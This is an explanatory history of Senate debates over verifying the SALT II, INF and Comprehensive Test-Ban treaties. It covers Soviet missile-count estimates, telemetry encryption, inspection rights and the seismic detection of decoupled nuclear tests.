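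The answer depends on whether the same error affects both measurements. A bathroom scale that reads 10 percent heavy will still show correctly that somebody has gained 5 percent. Much of the analysts' error could cancel out in the same way if they measured the old missile and the altered one with the same instruments and methods. Less of it would cancel if they had measured the old missile from Iran and had to measure the new one from somewhere else. Humphrey's comparison is therefore weaker than it looks as a general argument, but it became stronger once the posts in Iran had closed.

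Supporters preferred to talk about entirely new missiles. Brown testified in July that developing one took about a decade and 20 to 30 test flights, and that he found it "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union could do all this unnoticed. Milburn and Watman put numbers on the same idea. A new weapon has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Suppose the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, which they thought far too pessimistic. The chance of missing all four would be

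0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06.

This calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, which is plausible when each stage needs its own kind of concealment. But it covers a whole secret missile programme, so it cannot show whether the United States could tell a permitted change of 4 percent from a forbidden one of 8 percent. Brown's testimony had the same gap, which is what worried Glenn. He complained that Brown played down telemetry while the analysts called it key.

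### What the Intelligence Committee found

In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the short version of its review. It judged that the United States could monitor most of the counting limits with "high" or "high-moderate" confidence. Limits on weapons' characteristics were "far more difficult" to monitor because that depended on many systems working together, but the committee thought the United States could still monitor most of them with confidence between high and moderate. It had only "low" confidence in monitoring a few provisions, which it did not name publicly. It gave no numbers for any of these confidence levels.

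A footnote said that the grades described uncertainties in monitoring, such as probabilities of detection, and not the military significance of those uncertainties. The Soviet Union might gain little by breaking a provision rated "low", and a small miscount under a provision rated "high" might matter a good deal. The grades therefore could not settle whether verification of the treaty was "adequate", because that standard depends on military significance.

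The grades also applied only "under current Soviet practices". The committee warned that the Soviet Union could lower them by changing those practices, and that the treaty allowed some of these changes. Permitted changes alone might reduce confidence in the counts, and a combination of them could make weapon characteristics much harder to monitor. This qualification is serious because a government that decides to cheat is likely to change its practices first, so a grade of "high confidence" did not measure the chance of catching a determined cheat.

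Graybeal defended the treaty's loose wording on concealment. He argued that a precise list of forbidden measures would encourage the Soviet Union to find ways around it, and that listing the telemetry channels the United States needed would reveal which ones it could read.

Even so, the committee concluded that SALT II would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, since without a treaty the Soviet Union could hide whatever it liked. It also warned that parts of the American monitoring system were fragile and needed backups. The United States had just lost its monitoring sites in Iran, which showed how quickly part of the system could be lost.

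### The argument from SALT I

SALT II had not taken effect, so critics cited the Soviet record under its predecessor, the SALT I agreements of 1972. Those agreements had frozen the number of missile launchers and limited missile defences. Over the following years the United States raised eight questions about Soviet compliance, of which Graybeal considered four important.

The critics' best example was the SS-19. SALT I barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet negotiators refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, which covered anything significantly larger than the biggest existing light missile. The Soviet Union then replaced its SS-11 with the SS-19, which it fitted into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. By Garn's figures, the SS-19 could carry a payload of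 7,000 to 8,000 pounds, compared with 1,500 for the SS-11.

Garn called this a violation. The State Department, in a July 1979 report issued as part of the administration's defence, said it was not, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition. The State Department was right about the wording of the agreement. Graybeal went further and told senators that nobody should have dreamed that the limit on silo dimensions would keep the SS-19 out.

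The episode is better evidence about monitoring than about cheating. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, and the United States did not raise the matter until early 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA explained that analysts had needed time to determine the missile's volume with any precision. Humphrey pointed out that the analysts still had the Iranian posts at that time and faced less coded telemetry, and he asked how long they would need for the five new missiles the Soviet Union was developing. His question was a good one, although the analysts were not responsible for all of the delay. Graybeal said that officials had also argued among themselves about how to approach the problem.

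The State Department maintained that SALT II had removed the ambiguity by drawing a clear line between light and heavy missiles, based on launch weight and payload. Glenn doubted this, since the United States had given figures for the line (90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of payload) only in a unilateral statement, and the Soviet side had not responded to it. McCrory answered that the figures described only a future American missile. Glenn thought he had seen the same problem before, and Graybeal agreed with him at least that Soviet silence did not mean consent.

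Under SALT I, US intelligence had made mistakes even in counting launchers, one of the quantities that satellites were supposed to count best. The agreement let the Soviet Union put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines if it dismantled older ones in exchange. In 1975 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to report 6 launchers above that number, but it reported 23. The CIA checked and found that the Soviet figure was correct. The mistake seems to have been mainly about whether a submarine had left port for sea trials, which was when its launchers began to count, and less about whether the submarine existed. The Soviet Union had not breached the agreement, since it had already started to dismantle 34 old launchers.

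The following year the Soviet Union missed the deadline for dismantling 41 launchers. It admitted this before the United States could complain. Graybeal called the delay a clear breach of the agreed procedures, and the only one he knew of. McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than SALT I allowed.

The two sides mostly agreed on the facts about concealment. The State Department acknowledged that the Soviet Union had hidden much more of its weapons work in 1974 than before, and said that this expansion had ended by early 1975, after the United States objected. The Intelligence Committee confirmed that American pressure had halted the expansion, but expected nearly all the existing concealment to continue. Garn said he had seen pictures of hidden submarines, but that "we won't find the good ones". The United States had also put shelters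 of about 2,700 square feet over its own missile silos while it worked on them. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate Soviet complaint. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979.

Several other charges turned out to be false alarms. Garn's list of violations included 150 extra silos, which the Soviet Union said were for launch control. American officials had also suspected that the silos were for missiles, but by 1977 they had accepted the Soviet explanation. Press reports that the Soviet Union had blinded American satellites with lasers were based on events in 1975, which analysts traced to large fires along broken gas pipelines.

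### Garn's charge of suppression

Garn's more serious accusation was that several administrations, including Carter's, had deliberately kept Soviet violations from the public. He said Carter's officials were also concealing the damage done by the loss of Iran and by a spy case in which William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, sold the Soviet Union the manual for the KH-11 satellite for $3,000. According to Garn, more than a dozen other copies had been missing for over a year. He also complained that officials released secrets when it suited them, citing a *New York Times* article that described the U-2 plan in nearly as much detail as a top-secret briefing he had attended the day before.

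The Intelligence Committee, on which Garn sat, partly supported his claim. It found that under SALT I, intelligence about possible Soviet violations had for a time been withheld from executive branch officials who needed it. Humphrey, relying on an article by Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, counted six cases and blamed Henry Kissinger. He wrote that each delay lasted more than two months and one lasted almost six months. The heads of the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency told the committee that they understood their duty to keep it informed about SALT II.

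Withheld intelligence about a possible violation does not prove that a violation took place. Speaking for the administration, Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the Senate that every Soviet practice the United States had questioned had either stopped or, on further information, proved to be no cause for concern. He said none had affected the strategic balance. This is a fair summary of the silos but not of the SS-19, which the Soviet Union kept deploying and which SALT II then accepted as the upper limit for a light missile.

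Both sides said secrecy kept them from disclosing some of their evidence. Garn said he could not prove his claims about Iran without breaking security rules. A White House aide told Newsweek that there were answers to all the charges, but some were too sensitive even for a closed session of the Senate.

### Glenn, Goldwater and the missing vote

Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, had spent hundreds of hours on verification, and other senators looked to him for guidance. He said he wanted to vote for the treaty. He planned to use a speech at a submarine christening in April to say that the loss of Iran left him with very serious doubts about verification, and to propose some remedies. In a half-hour phone call, President Carter persuaded him to cut those passages. Rosalynn Carter, who also spoke at the christening, assured the audience that any treaty her husband signed would be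 verifiable.

By late July Glenn had three conditions in mind. The Soviet Union should stop coding its telemetry, the administration should tell Congress whenever it took a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission, and both countries should announce all their missile tests in advance. With advance notice, the Pentagon could have its satellites, planes and ships in position and recover some of the monitoring ability it had lost in Iran. But State Department aides thought the Soviet government would probably refuse.

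Glenn's second condition came from his doubt, expressed at the September hearing, that officials who had spent millions of dollars selling the treaty would want to announce a violation soon after it took effect. Graybeal disagreed. In his experience, supporters of arms control had the strongest reason to raise problems early, because an unanswered question would fester and undermine the agreement.

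Marsh (1979), in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, reported that Barry Goldwater, the Republican vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, had dropped the doubts he held in March. He had read the committee's 14-volume classified study, and his knowledge of electronics helped convince him that the United States could adequately verify the treaty. He still intended to vote against it. An observer told Marsh that senators could interpret the study either way, and Glenn had read it without reaching a conclusion.

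Joseph Biden, a Democrat, told Time that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the Senate. By the end of July, though, he had decided the treaty was verifiable, and the argument in the Armed Services Committee was moving to military spending. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, would support the treaty only if the defence budget grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. The Senate never voted on it, so it is unknown how many senators would have rejected SALT II because they doubted that the United States could catch cheating. The administration announced that it would keep to the treaty's terms anyway, which Humphrey called irresponsible. He cited reports that the Soviet Union had tested a new submarine missile that same month with more than 70 percent of its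 telemetry in code.

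## Why did US agencies disagree about Soviet missile numbers during the INF debate?

US agencies disagreed about how many spare missiles the Soviet Union had in storage. SALT II had limited launchers because American satellites could count them, but the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required both countries to destroy the missiles themselves, including spares. By February 1988, the agencies' main estimates for the SS-20 missile ranged from 700 to 1,200, while the Soviet Union had declared about 650.

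The SS-20 was the main reason for the treaty. It was a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe from Soviet soil. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977, and in 1979 NATO decided to put comparable American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1987.

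### What the treaty banned and where inspectors could go

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). Each side had to destroy its missiles and their launchers, within 18 months for missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and within three years for the rest. Congressional Quarterly counted 859 American missiles and 1,836 Soviet ones in a report that the CIA filed with its February 1988 testimony on monitoring the treaty.

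The Soviet Union listed 128 sites where it had made, tested, repaired, stored or deployed the missiles, and the United States listed 30. Inspectors could visit the listed sites to check the declared numbers, watch the missiles being destroyed, and return to confirm that the sites had closed. For 13 years they could also make a limited number of short-notice visits each year to most of these sites. They named the site only after landing, and the host country then had nine hours to get them there. Thirty Americans could live outside the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and eight times a year they could look inside missile canisters leaving the plant.

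Inspectors had no right to visit a place that was not on the list, however suspicious it looked. The Reagan administration had originally wanted to inspect almost any place in the Soviet Union that could hold a banned missile. But American intelligence experts, military officers and weapons developers did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access in the United States, Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times. In November 1987 a White House aide proposed a compromise that became known as the "Froot Loops plan". Under the plan, the Soviet Union could ask to inspect an American breakfast cereal factory, for example, but each government would keep a secret list of sites it would not open. The chief Soviet negotiator dismissed the idea, and the administration dropped it.

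The treaty also left out the bases of the SS-25, a larger and longer-range missile that remained legal. The SS-25's first stage looked like the SS-20's, and the Soviet Union had assembled both missiles at Votkinsk. To make it easier to check by satellite that no SS-20s were hidden at these bases, the Soviet Union agreed to open the roofs of the SS-25 garages up to six times a year while it was eliminating its banned missiles.

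Outside the listed sites, the United States depended on its own satellites and other intelligence. PSR's *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF*, a contractor's study, had concluded that inspection could add to national technical means but not replace them, and that it was useful for clearing up ambiguities that satellites had found.

### Why the starting count mattered

If the Soviet Union had declared 650 SS-20s but owned 950, inspectors could have visited every listed site, counted 650 missiles, watched the Soviet Union destroy them all and reported full compliance. The other 300 would have remained in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter. The guards at the Votkinsk plant could have stopped new SS-20s from leaving, but could not have found those that had left years before.

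A total ban partly makes up for this by making violations easier to prove. An analyst who sees one missile on a satellite photograph has found a violation if the deadline for destruction has passed, whereas under a limit of 100 missiles the analyst would still have to show that the other side has more than 100. Even before the deadline, an SS-20 that was neither at a listed location nor in transit between listed locations would have broken the treaty. The administration gave this advantage as its reason for accepting narrower inspection rights. By the same reasoning, Nitze said that START needed inspections of suspect sites because it would limit missiles without banning them.

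But while the ban makes any sighting of a missile more conclusive, it doesn't help the United States spot one, and Congress had reason to worry that sightings were unlikely. In November 1987 the House Intelligence Committee finished a three-year study of arms control monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns* reported that the study found gaps in the ability to monitor, among other things, the large stocks of undeployed missiles that the INF Treaty would cover.

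### One launcher, how many missiles?

An SS-20 launcher was a vehicle that carried, raised and fired a missile, and its crew could then load another. The launchers operated from known bases, so analysts could estimate their number. Counting missiles was much harder because each one stayed inside a canister. Soviet negotiators at first refused to supply even a photograph of an SS-20, arguing that the Americans would never see one outside its canister. They sent a photograph on the morning of the signing.

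The agencies seem to have agreed roughly on the number of launchers and disagreed mostly about how many spare missiles went with each one. The administration counted 441 deployed missiles, one for each launcher. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reportedly estimated that 800 to 900 missiles were in the field, assuming one spare for each launcher, which implies 400 to 450 launchers.

The table below gives the estimates that Peter Samuel reported in the New York City Tribune in January and February 1988. The last column shows each figure divided by 441.

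| Source | SS-20 missiles | Missiles per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Soviet declaration | about 650 | 1.5 |
| CIA and State Department, revised | about 700 | 1.6 |
| Draft joint estimate for 1988 | 950 | 2.2 |
| DIA | 1,000–1,200 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Highest estimate by some analysts | 2,250 | 5.1 |

The DIA's figure is the easiest to reconstruct. One missile and one reload for each launcher make 882. The agency then added 200 to 300 stored missiles, which the Soviet Union would have needed for test firings and to replace damaged missiles. The figure of 2,250 came from indications that the Soviet Union planned four reloads for each launcher. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, cited it in a memorandum to his colleagues. He acknowledged that the number was derived but thought the assumptions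 behind it were reasonable.

The Pentagon did have evidence for reloads. The Soviet Union had designed the SS-20 system to fire more than once, and the Pentagon's annual publication on Soviet forces regularly showed SS-20 units with spare missiles. This evidence indicated how the Soviet army meant to fight, but not how many spares the factory had built.

The CIA's reasoning is harder to judge. The agency has released part of *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a file prepared for its director, William Webster, but the released pages contain no such estimate. The CIA's first figure was clearly too low if the Soviet Union had the 650 missiles it declared. According to Samuel, the discrepancy embarrassed the CIA and the State Department, which then raised their estimate to 700. Treaty supporters could not fairly cite the new estimate as independent confirmation of the Soviet figure, because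 the CIA had seen that figure before revising its own.

The Soviet declaration of 650 missiles is nonetheless some evidence of honesty. A government that planned to hide missiles, and knew that the CIA expected 550 to 600, could have declared 600 and kept another 50 without raising the CIA's suspicions. In 1975, the Soviet Union had also reported more submarine launchers than the CIA expected, and the CIA had found the Soviet figure correct. But the Soviet Union may not have known the CIA's estimate in 1987, and a government with 1,200 missiles could have declared 650 because exceeding the estimate would make it look honest.

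Analysts from several agencies negotiated the draft joint estimate of 950, which had to be acceptable to a majority of the working group. It is exactly halfway between the CIA's 700 and the top of the DIA's range, though that may be a coincidence. Because the estimate was negotiated, senators should not have treated it as a third, separate count.

Analysts also had to decide what had happened to missiles they had lost track of. Samuel wrote that the Soviet Union had converted two SS-20 bases for the SS-25 between 1984 and 1987, and that analysts had lost sight of 36 SS-20s during the conversion. The Soviet Union could have sent them to other bases, put them in declared storage or hidden them. An analyst who expected the Soviet Union to cheat would naturally have assumed they were hidden, but the disappearance alone did not support that explanation over the other two.

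### The reported pressure on Perroots

Samuel also reported, citing unnamed sources, that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower his estimate at a meeting in late January. One source said that this was an order, and that Perroots was told he could be blamed for embarrassing the administration and endangering the treaty. Perroots reportedly refused, saying that no new intelligence cast doubt on his figure, and the meeting ended without a decision.

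This would be a serious charge if true, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on one newspaper reporter, whose article places the meeting on a Thursday in one paragraph and a Friday in another. No public confirmation or denial is known. The newspaper's sources may also have overlapped with Helms's, since Samuel wrote that secret material Helms had obtained seemed to cover matters the Tribune had reported two months earlier. The story is plausible because the administration badly wanted the treaty and the DIA's figure was inconvenient, but that is not enough to treat it as established.

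If the meeting took place, asking Perroots to reconsider his estimate would have been acceptable, because the Soviet declaration was new information and the CIA had already changed its own estimate in response. Perroots could reasonably have answered that a declaration by the government under suspicion was not intelligence. The reported threat would have been improper, because the political consequences of an estimate are not evidence of how many missiles there are.

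### Helms's hidden force

Helms accused the Soviet Union of already violating the treaty by concealing between 165 and 300 SS-20s. The Christian Science Monitor traced his charge to a past DIA estimate. However, his upper figure of 300 equals the difference between the draft joint estimate and the Soviet declaration, while the DIA's range of 1,000 to 1,200 would have implied 350 to 550 hidden missiles. The treaty had not entered into force, so strictly speaking the Soviet Union could not yet have violated its limits, but a false declaration would have shown that it was preparing to violate them.

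On 25 January, at a public Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Helms had an aide carry a top-secret document to Secretary of State George Shultz and asked Shultz to confirm that it was genuine. Shultz declined to open it. He said that it seemed to be a set of quotations from highly classified material, that he did not know how Helms had obtained it, and that the committee should discuss it with intelligence officials in a closed session. The public heard the accusation but could not see the evidence, as with Garn's claims about Iran in 1979.

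Helms had distrusted the CIA for years. In October 1985 he wrote to Reagan that the agency had been underestimating Soviet intentions and capabilities for 25 years, and asked whether Soviet moles might have influenced its work. CIA staff put this letter and a reply to it in the file for Webster's hearing. Helms was therefore unlikely to accept the CIA's lower figure, however the agency had reached it.

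Administration officials cited the CIA's estimate, but they also argued that a hidden force would not matter much. Nitze had said in his December speech that the United States would detect the tests, training and bases it needed. Carlucci told senators that missiles the Soviet Union could not test would quickly lose their military value. Carlucci's predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, told Helms that he did not know whether the extra missiles existed, but that any that did would soon become unreliable. United Press International reported that Weinberger still expected some Soviet cheating, and Helms said the Soviets would cheat just to stay in practice. The two agreed that the United States should have specific plans for responding.

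If the officials were right, senators did not have to choose between the CIA's and the DIA's estimates. The US count could be off by 300 missiles and verification would still be effective in Nitze's sense, as long as those missiles decayed before they could do any harm.

### How long would a hidden missile stay usable?

The argument depends on how many years "soon" means, and none of the three men gave a number. Three hundred SS-20s could carry 900 warheads. Two invented failure rates show how much the timing matters. If a tenth of the working missiles failed each year, about 177 would still work after five years. They could carry about 530 warheads, more than the 429 American warheads that the Foreign Relations Committee staff estimated the treaty would remove from front-line service. If half of the working missiles failed each year, about nine would still work by then.

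The decay would also have started later than the officials implied. The treaty banned flight tests as soon as it entered into force, but it let each side destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them during the first six months. The Soviet Union could not encode the data from these launches, so the United States would learn from them too, but Soviet engineers would still find out whether SS-20s of a certain age flew properly. Soviet crews could also keep practising with declared missiles until they had to give them up, perhaps nearly three years later for some missiles. The argument about decay does not cover this period, when a hidden SS-20 would have been most useful.

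After that, the SS-25 might have helped, because the Soviet Union could go on testing it and training crews to drive, hide and fire it. The two missiles were not interchangeable, so this practice would not have kept SS-20 crews fully trained, but it would have preserved some of their skills. Engineers can also learn something about a stored missile without launching it, for example by X-raying its solid fuel for cracks, as manufacturers routinely do. None of this replaces flight tests, but it could slow the decay.

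Nitze's claim that the United States would detect training and basing is also weaker than his claim about tests, because a truck in a forest is easier to hide from American sensors than a missile launch. Samuel cited intelligence assessments that gave the United States only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20 (the released copy is badly blurred, but the figure seems to be 20). In December 1986, a working group had told the director of central intelligence that the agencies had limited ability to find and track mobile missiles. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that year had also delayed the launch of a satellite intended for the search.

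Samuel did not say what period the 20 percent covered or how the Soviet Union was supposed to be hiding the missile. The chance of finding at least one of ten such missiles could be as high as 89 percent, but it could be much lower if all ten were hidden the same way, as with hidden nuclear tests. The figure was for a deployed missile, which has to move and needs a crew. A missile kept in a warehouse would presumably be harder to find, but also further from being ready to fire.

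The need for launchers supported the officials' case better than decay did. The agencies disagreed mainly about reload missiles, which are useless without launchers. The treaty also required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 launchers, so a hidden force would have needed hidden launchers, and the reported estimates did not suggest a large undeclared stock of them. The Soviet Union might have adapted SS-25 launchers, but American analysts would have had more chances to notice that than to notice missiles stored in a warehouse.

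How reliable the missiles had to be would also depend on their purpose. A general planning a surprise attack needs to know that most of his missiles will work. He cannot know this without tests, which should discourage him from attacking even if the missiles are sound. Missiles meant only to frighten opponents can be much less reliable. Dewey had warned that a sudden increase in Soviet nuclear strength would be especially destabilizing if Moscow revealed it during a crisis. To frighten NATO in this way, an old SS-20 would only have to look as if it might work, since NATO could not be sure that it would fail.

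But the Soviet Union had little need to hide SS-20s. Halsted, a former spokesman for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Carter, pointed out in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that the SS-25 could hit every target the SS-20 had covered. He saw no reason for the Soviets to go to the expense of hiding a banned missile when they could openly build more of a legal one. He was also skeptical of the treaty's inspections. He thought that if inspectors visited a suspicious site and found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence.

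Critics used the same fact against the treaty, arguing that banning SS-20s achieved little if SS-25s could hit the same targets. General Bernard Rogers, who had commanded NATO's forces until 1987, calculated that the Soviet Union was giving up only about 3 percent of its nuclear warheads and that nearly all the rest could still reach Western Europe. His main objection was that NATO would lose its Pershing II missiles, which could hit targets in the Soviet Union within 13 minutes of launch. That objection did not depend on whether Moscow owned 650 SS-20s or 1,200. His 3 percent figure also makes the hidden force Helms alleged look less dangerous, since its 900 warheads would add little to the thousands that the treaty left alone.

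These arguments suggest that a large hidden force probably would not have benefited Moscow, although "soon" was never an adequate answer to Helms. The officials' case was weaker for a force that Moscow might use in its first three years than for one meant to last ten.

### What the Senate asked for

The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than 250 intelligence documents and held 15 closed hearings on the treaty, according to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989). The committee examined Soviet options and incentives for cheating, and asked the Defense Department how much cheating would be militarily significant. Its classified report was 350 pages long, while its public report, *The INF Treaty monitoring and verification capabilities* (1988), published on 21 April, was nine pages.

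The committee also got the administration to promise to pay for more intelligence collection, so that the United States could satisfactorily monitor the INF Treaty and possible later agreements. This suggests that the committee did not think the existing systems were good enough. Robert Dole, the Republican leader, had drawn a similar conclusion after intelligence officials assured him that they could monitor the treaty if they had adequate resources.

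A dispute over inspections then threatened to delay the vote. The Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble* reported that David Boren, the committee's Democratic chairman, and William Cohen, its senior Republican, left a closed meeting disappointed with the administration's assurances. They said they would ask the Senate's leaders to postpone the debate until the two governments had settled the matter. Among other things, the committee wanted to ensure that American inspectors at Votkinsk could examine SS-25s as they left the plant. The SS-25 was larger than the SS-20, so its canister was an obvious place to hide one. Senators helped draft the American negotiating statement on inspections, and the committee reported that the two governments had resolved the issue before the Moscow summit.

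Other proposals concerned what would happen if inspections failed or found a violation. Ericson (1988), in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, noted that either side could cancel an inspection for *force majeure*, meaning events beyond its control. He worried that Washington might take this to mean bad weather while Moscow took it to include a broken-down vehicle, and he wanted the Senate to settle such questions before ratification. The Press' *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* (1988) reported that Dole, who supported the treaty, wanted an amendment requiring the United States to suspend its own obligations or "take some proportionate response" if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Helms asked the Foreign Relations Committee to wait for a legally required verification report that the administration had not yet delivered.

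After 21 days of hearings, the Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*, the committee concluded that the critics' most serious concern was "probably" unfounded. This concern was that American satellites could not easily detect significant Soviet violations. The Senate consented to the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Its best-known condition limited how far later presidents could reinterpret the treaty and had little to do with detecting hidden missiles. Helms and Humphrey voted against the treaty. Humphrey had questioned the monitoring of SALT II eight years earlier.

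## What did senators hear in 1999 about the smallest nuclear test that could be detected?

The dispute over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 was about how large a nuclear explosion another country could hide. Two scientific societies said that an experienced country might hide a test of at most a few kilotons. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, told the Senate that a cheating country could hide a 70-kiloton test, more than four times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

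### A limit of zero and a goal of a few kilotons

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has no end date, although a country may withdraw to protect its supreme national interests, and it will enter into force only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Its International Monitoring System was planned to have 321 stations, about a third of which were already sending data in late 1999 (Meier 1999, *Verifying the CTBT*). The stations record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material. Inspectors may also visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once the treaty is in force.

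The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives shock a small amount of nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States and Russia conducted these underground, using much of the equipment from their earlier nuclear tests. Outside observers therefore have trouble telling a legal experiment with no nuclear yield from an illegal one with a tiny yield.

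The American government's goal was much easier than verifying that no tests of any size took place. A presidential directive called for a system that could identify, "with high confidence", a hidden nuclear test of a few kilotons and attribute it to a country, according to Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University who supported the test ban, had helped negotiate an earlier testing treaty.

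Some supporters conceded that the treaty banned tests that might go undetected. Harry Reid of Nevada said in the Congressional Record (1999) that very small tests, and larger ones in cavities, might escape detection, but that the treaty's benefits far outweighed this. Opponents thought this problem was reason enough to reject the treaty. Lott quoted James Woolsey, Clinton's first director of central intelligence, who did not believe that "the zero level is verifiable". Senator Larry Craig of Idaho argued in the Congressional Record that earlier administrations had discussed bans that would allow tests below a certain size because nobody could verify a ban on those tests.

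Allowing tests below a set yield would also have caused problems. Sykes thought a limit of 0.1 to 1 kiloton would make governments suspect each other of muffling larger tests so that they appeared to fall below it. A limit of 10 kilotons would be easier to monitor, but it would let countries test new hydrogen bombs, which the treaty was largely meant to prevent.

### Turning ground motion into kilotons

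Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield by measuring its magnitude and comparing it with explosions of known size. Each whole step on the magnitude scale means ten times as much ground motion. Sykes cited chemical explosions in Kazakhstan that show roughly how magnitude changes with yield. An explosion of 25 tons produced a magnitude of about 3.1, and one four times as large, at 100 tons, produced a magnitude of about 3.6.

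The conversion from magnitude to explosive yield also depends on the rock. The treaty's seismic stations were designed to detect events of magnitude 4 anywhere in the world. Sykes estimated that magnitude 4 corresponds to 0.2 to 0.5 kilotons in places where seismic waves travel efficiently, including much of Russia and North Korea, and to 0.8 to a few kilotons where they do not. In most of the northern hemisphere, events well below magnitude 4 could already be detected.

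These figures are for a bomb packed tightly into rock. Most of its energy goes into vaporizing and crushing the rock, but it still shakes the ground strongly. Decoupling means setting off the bomb in a cavity so large that the surrounding rock flexes and springs back, and most of the energy heats the gas inside. The decoupling factor is the ground motion from a packed explosion divided by the motion from a decoupled one of the same yield. A factor of 70 lowers the seismic magnitude by about 1.8.

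### Lott's 70 kilotons

Lott took his figure of 70 from Larry Turnbull, chief scientist of the intelligence agencies' arms control staff, who had said that decoupling could weaken a test's signal by a factor of up to 70. On 8 October Lott told the Senate that a 70-kiloton test could therefore look like a 1-kiloton test, which he said the treaty's monitoring system could not detect. Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test and said that every country of concern to the United States could decouple its tests.

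Lott's division is correct, but his conclusion about detection is wrong for most of the countries he was worried about. The monitoring system was designed to detect an undisguised one-kiloton explosion, but Meier reported that in August 1998 nine of its stations on five continents had detected and located a 0.1-kiloton chemical explosion in Kazakhstan.

The size of the cavity required is a bigger problem for Lott's claim. Sykes cited an Office of Technology Assessment calculation that fully decoupling 5 kilotons in salt, at a depth of 820 metres, would take a spherical cavity at least 86 metres across, big enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so 70 kilotons at the same depth would need 14 times the volume, or a sphere about 207 metres across.

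A shallower cavity would have to be even larger. A much deeper one would probably collapse, because salt slowly flows under pressure and an air-filled cavity is not stable below about 1,000 metres. The Soviet Union made 15 cavities in salt at 1,100 metres to store fuel, did not fill them quickly enough, and lost them all.

A nuclear explosion in salt can make a cavity big enough to decouple a second explosion with at most about 5 percent of the first one's yield. By that rule, a country would have to set off an explosion of about 1,400 kilotons without concealing it before it could hide a 70-kiloton one.

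Helms's claim about every country of concern has similar problems. Big cavities are easiest to make in salt, because miners can dissolve it and pump out the brine, but North Korea has no significant salt deposits. The method also takes about seven times the cavity's volume in water, which most of Iran, Libya and Pakistan lack.

Turnbull had better arguments than the senators who quoted him. He pointed out that mining and oil companies already dig large cavities in both salt and hard rock, and that digging one would cost little compared with producing the material for a bomb. He also thought a tester could keep radioactive gas and dust from escaping. William Leith of the US Geological Survey had circulated a chart of large underground spaces, which suggested that some in hard rock could decouple explosions of up to 15 kilotons.

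Sykes used Leith's data but put the limit at about 1.5 kilotons, because he considered the cavities' depth as well as their volume. Five of the ten hard-rock cavities on Leith's list, including a Norwegian skating rink, were far too shallow to contain a nuclear explosion. Hard rock also has cracks that could let gas escape. After the United States set off a kiloton of chemical explosives under Nevada in 1993, tracer gases kept reaching the surface along faults for months. A cheat might accept a smaller safety margin than an American test director, so 1.5 kilotons is not a firm limit, but escaping radioactive gas would be one of the surest ways to get caught.

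### From a factor of 2,000 to a factor of 70

The physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter had made much larger claims about decoupling around 1960. They said a big enough hole could make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton. They then told Congress lining the hole with a heat-absorbing material such as carbon could raise the factor to 2,000. Small nuclear explosions in Nevada later showed that the lining did not work, and the factor of 300 came down to 70. By then the United States had settled for a 1963 treaty that still allowed underground tests, and Sykes considers the claim a major reason why.

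James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in his memoirs that the idea of hiding a test in a big cavity was "a bizarre concept", contrived as part of a campaign against any test ban. He may have been right about the motive, but an explosion in a big cavity does shake the ground much less. Teller and Latter overstated the effect by a factor of about four, not counting the carbon.

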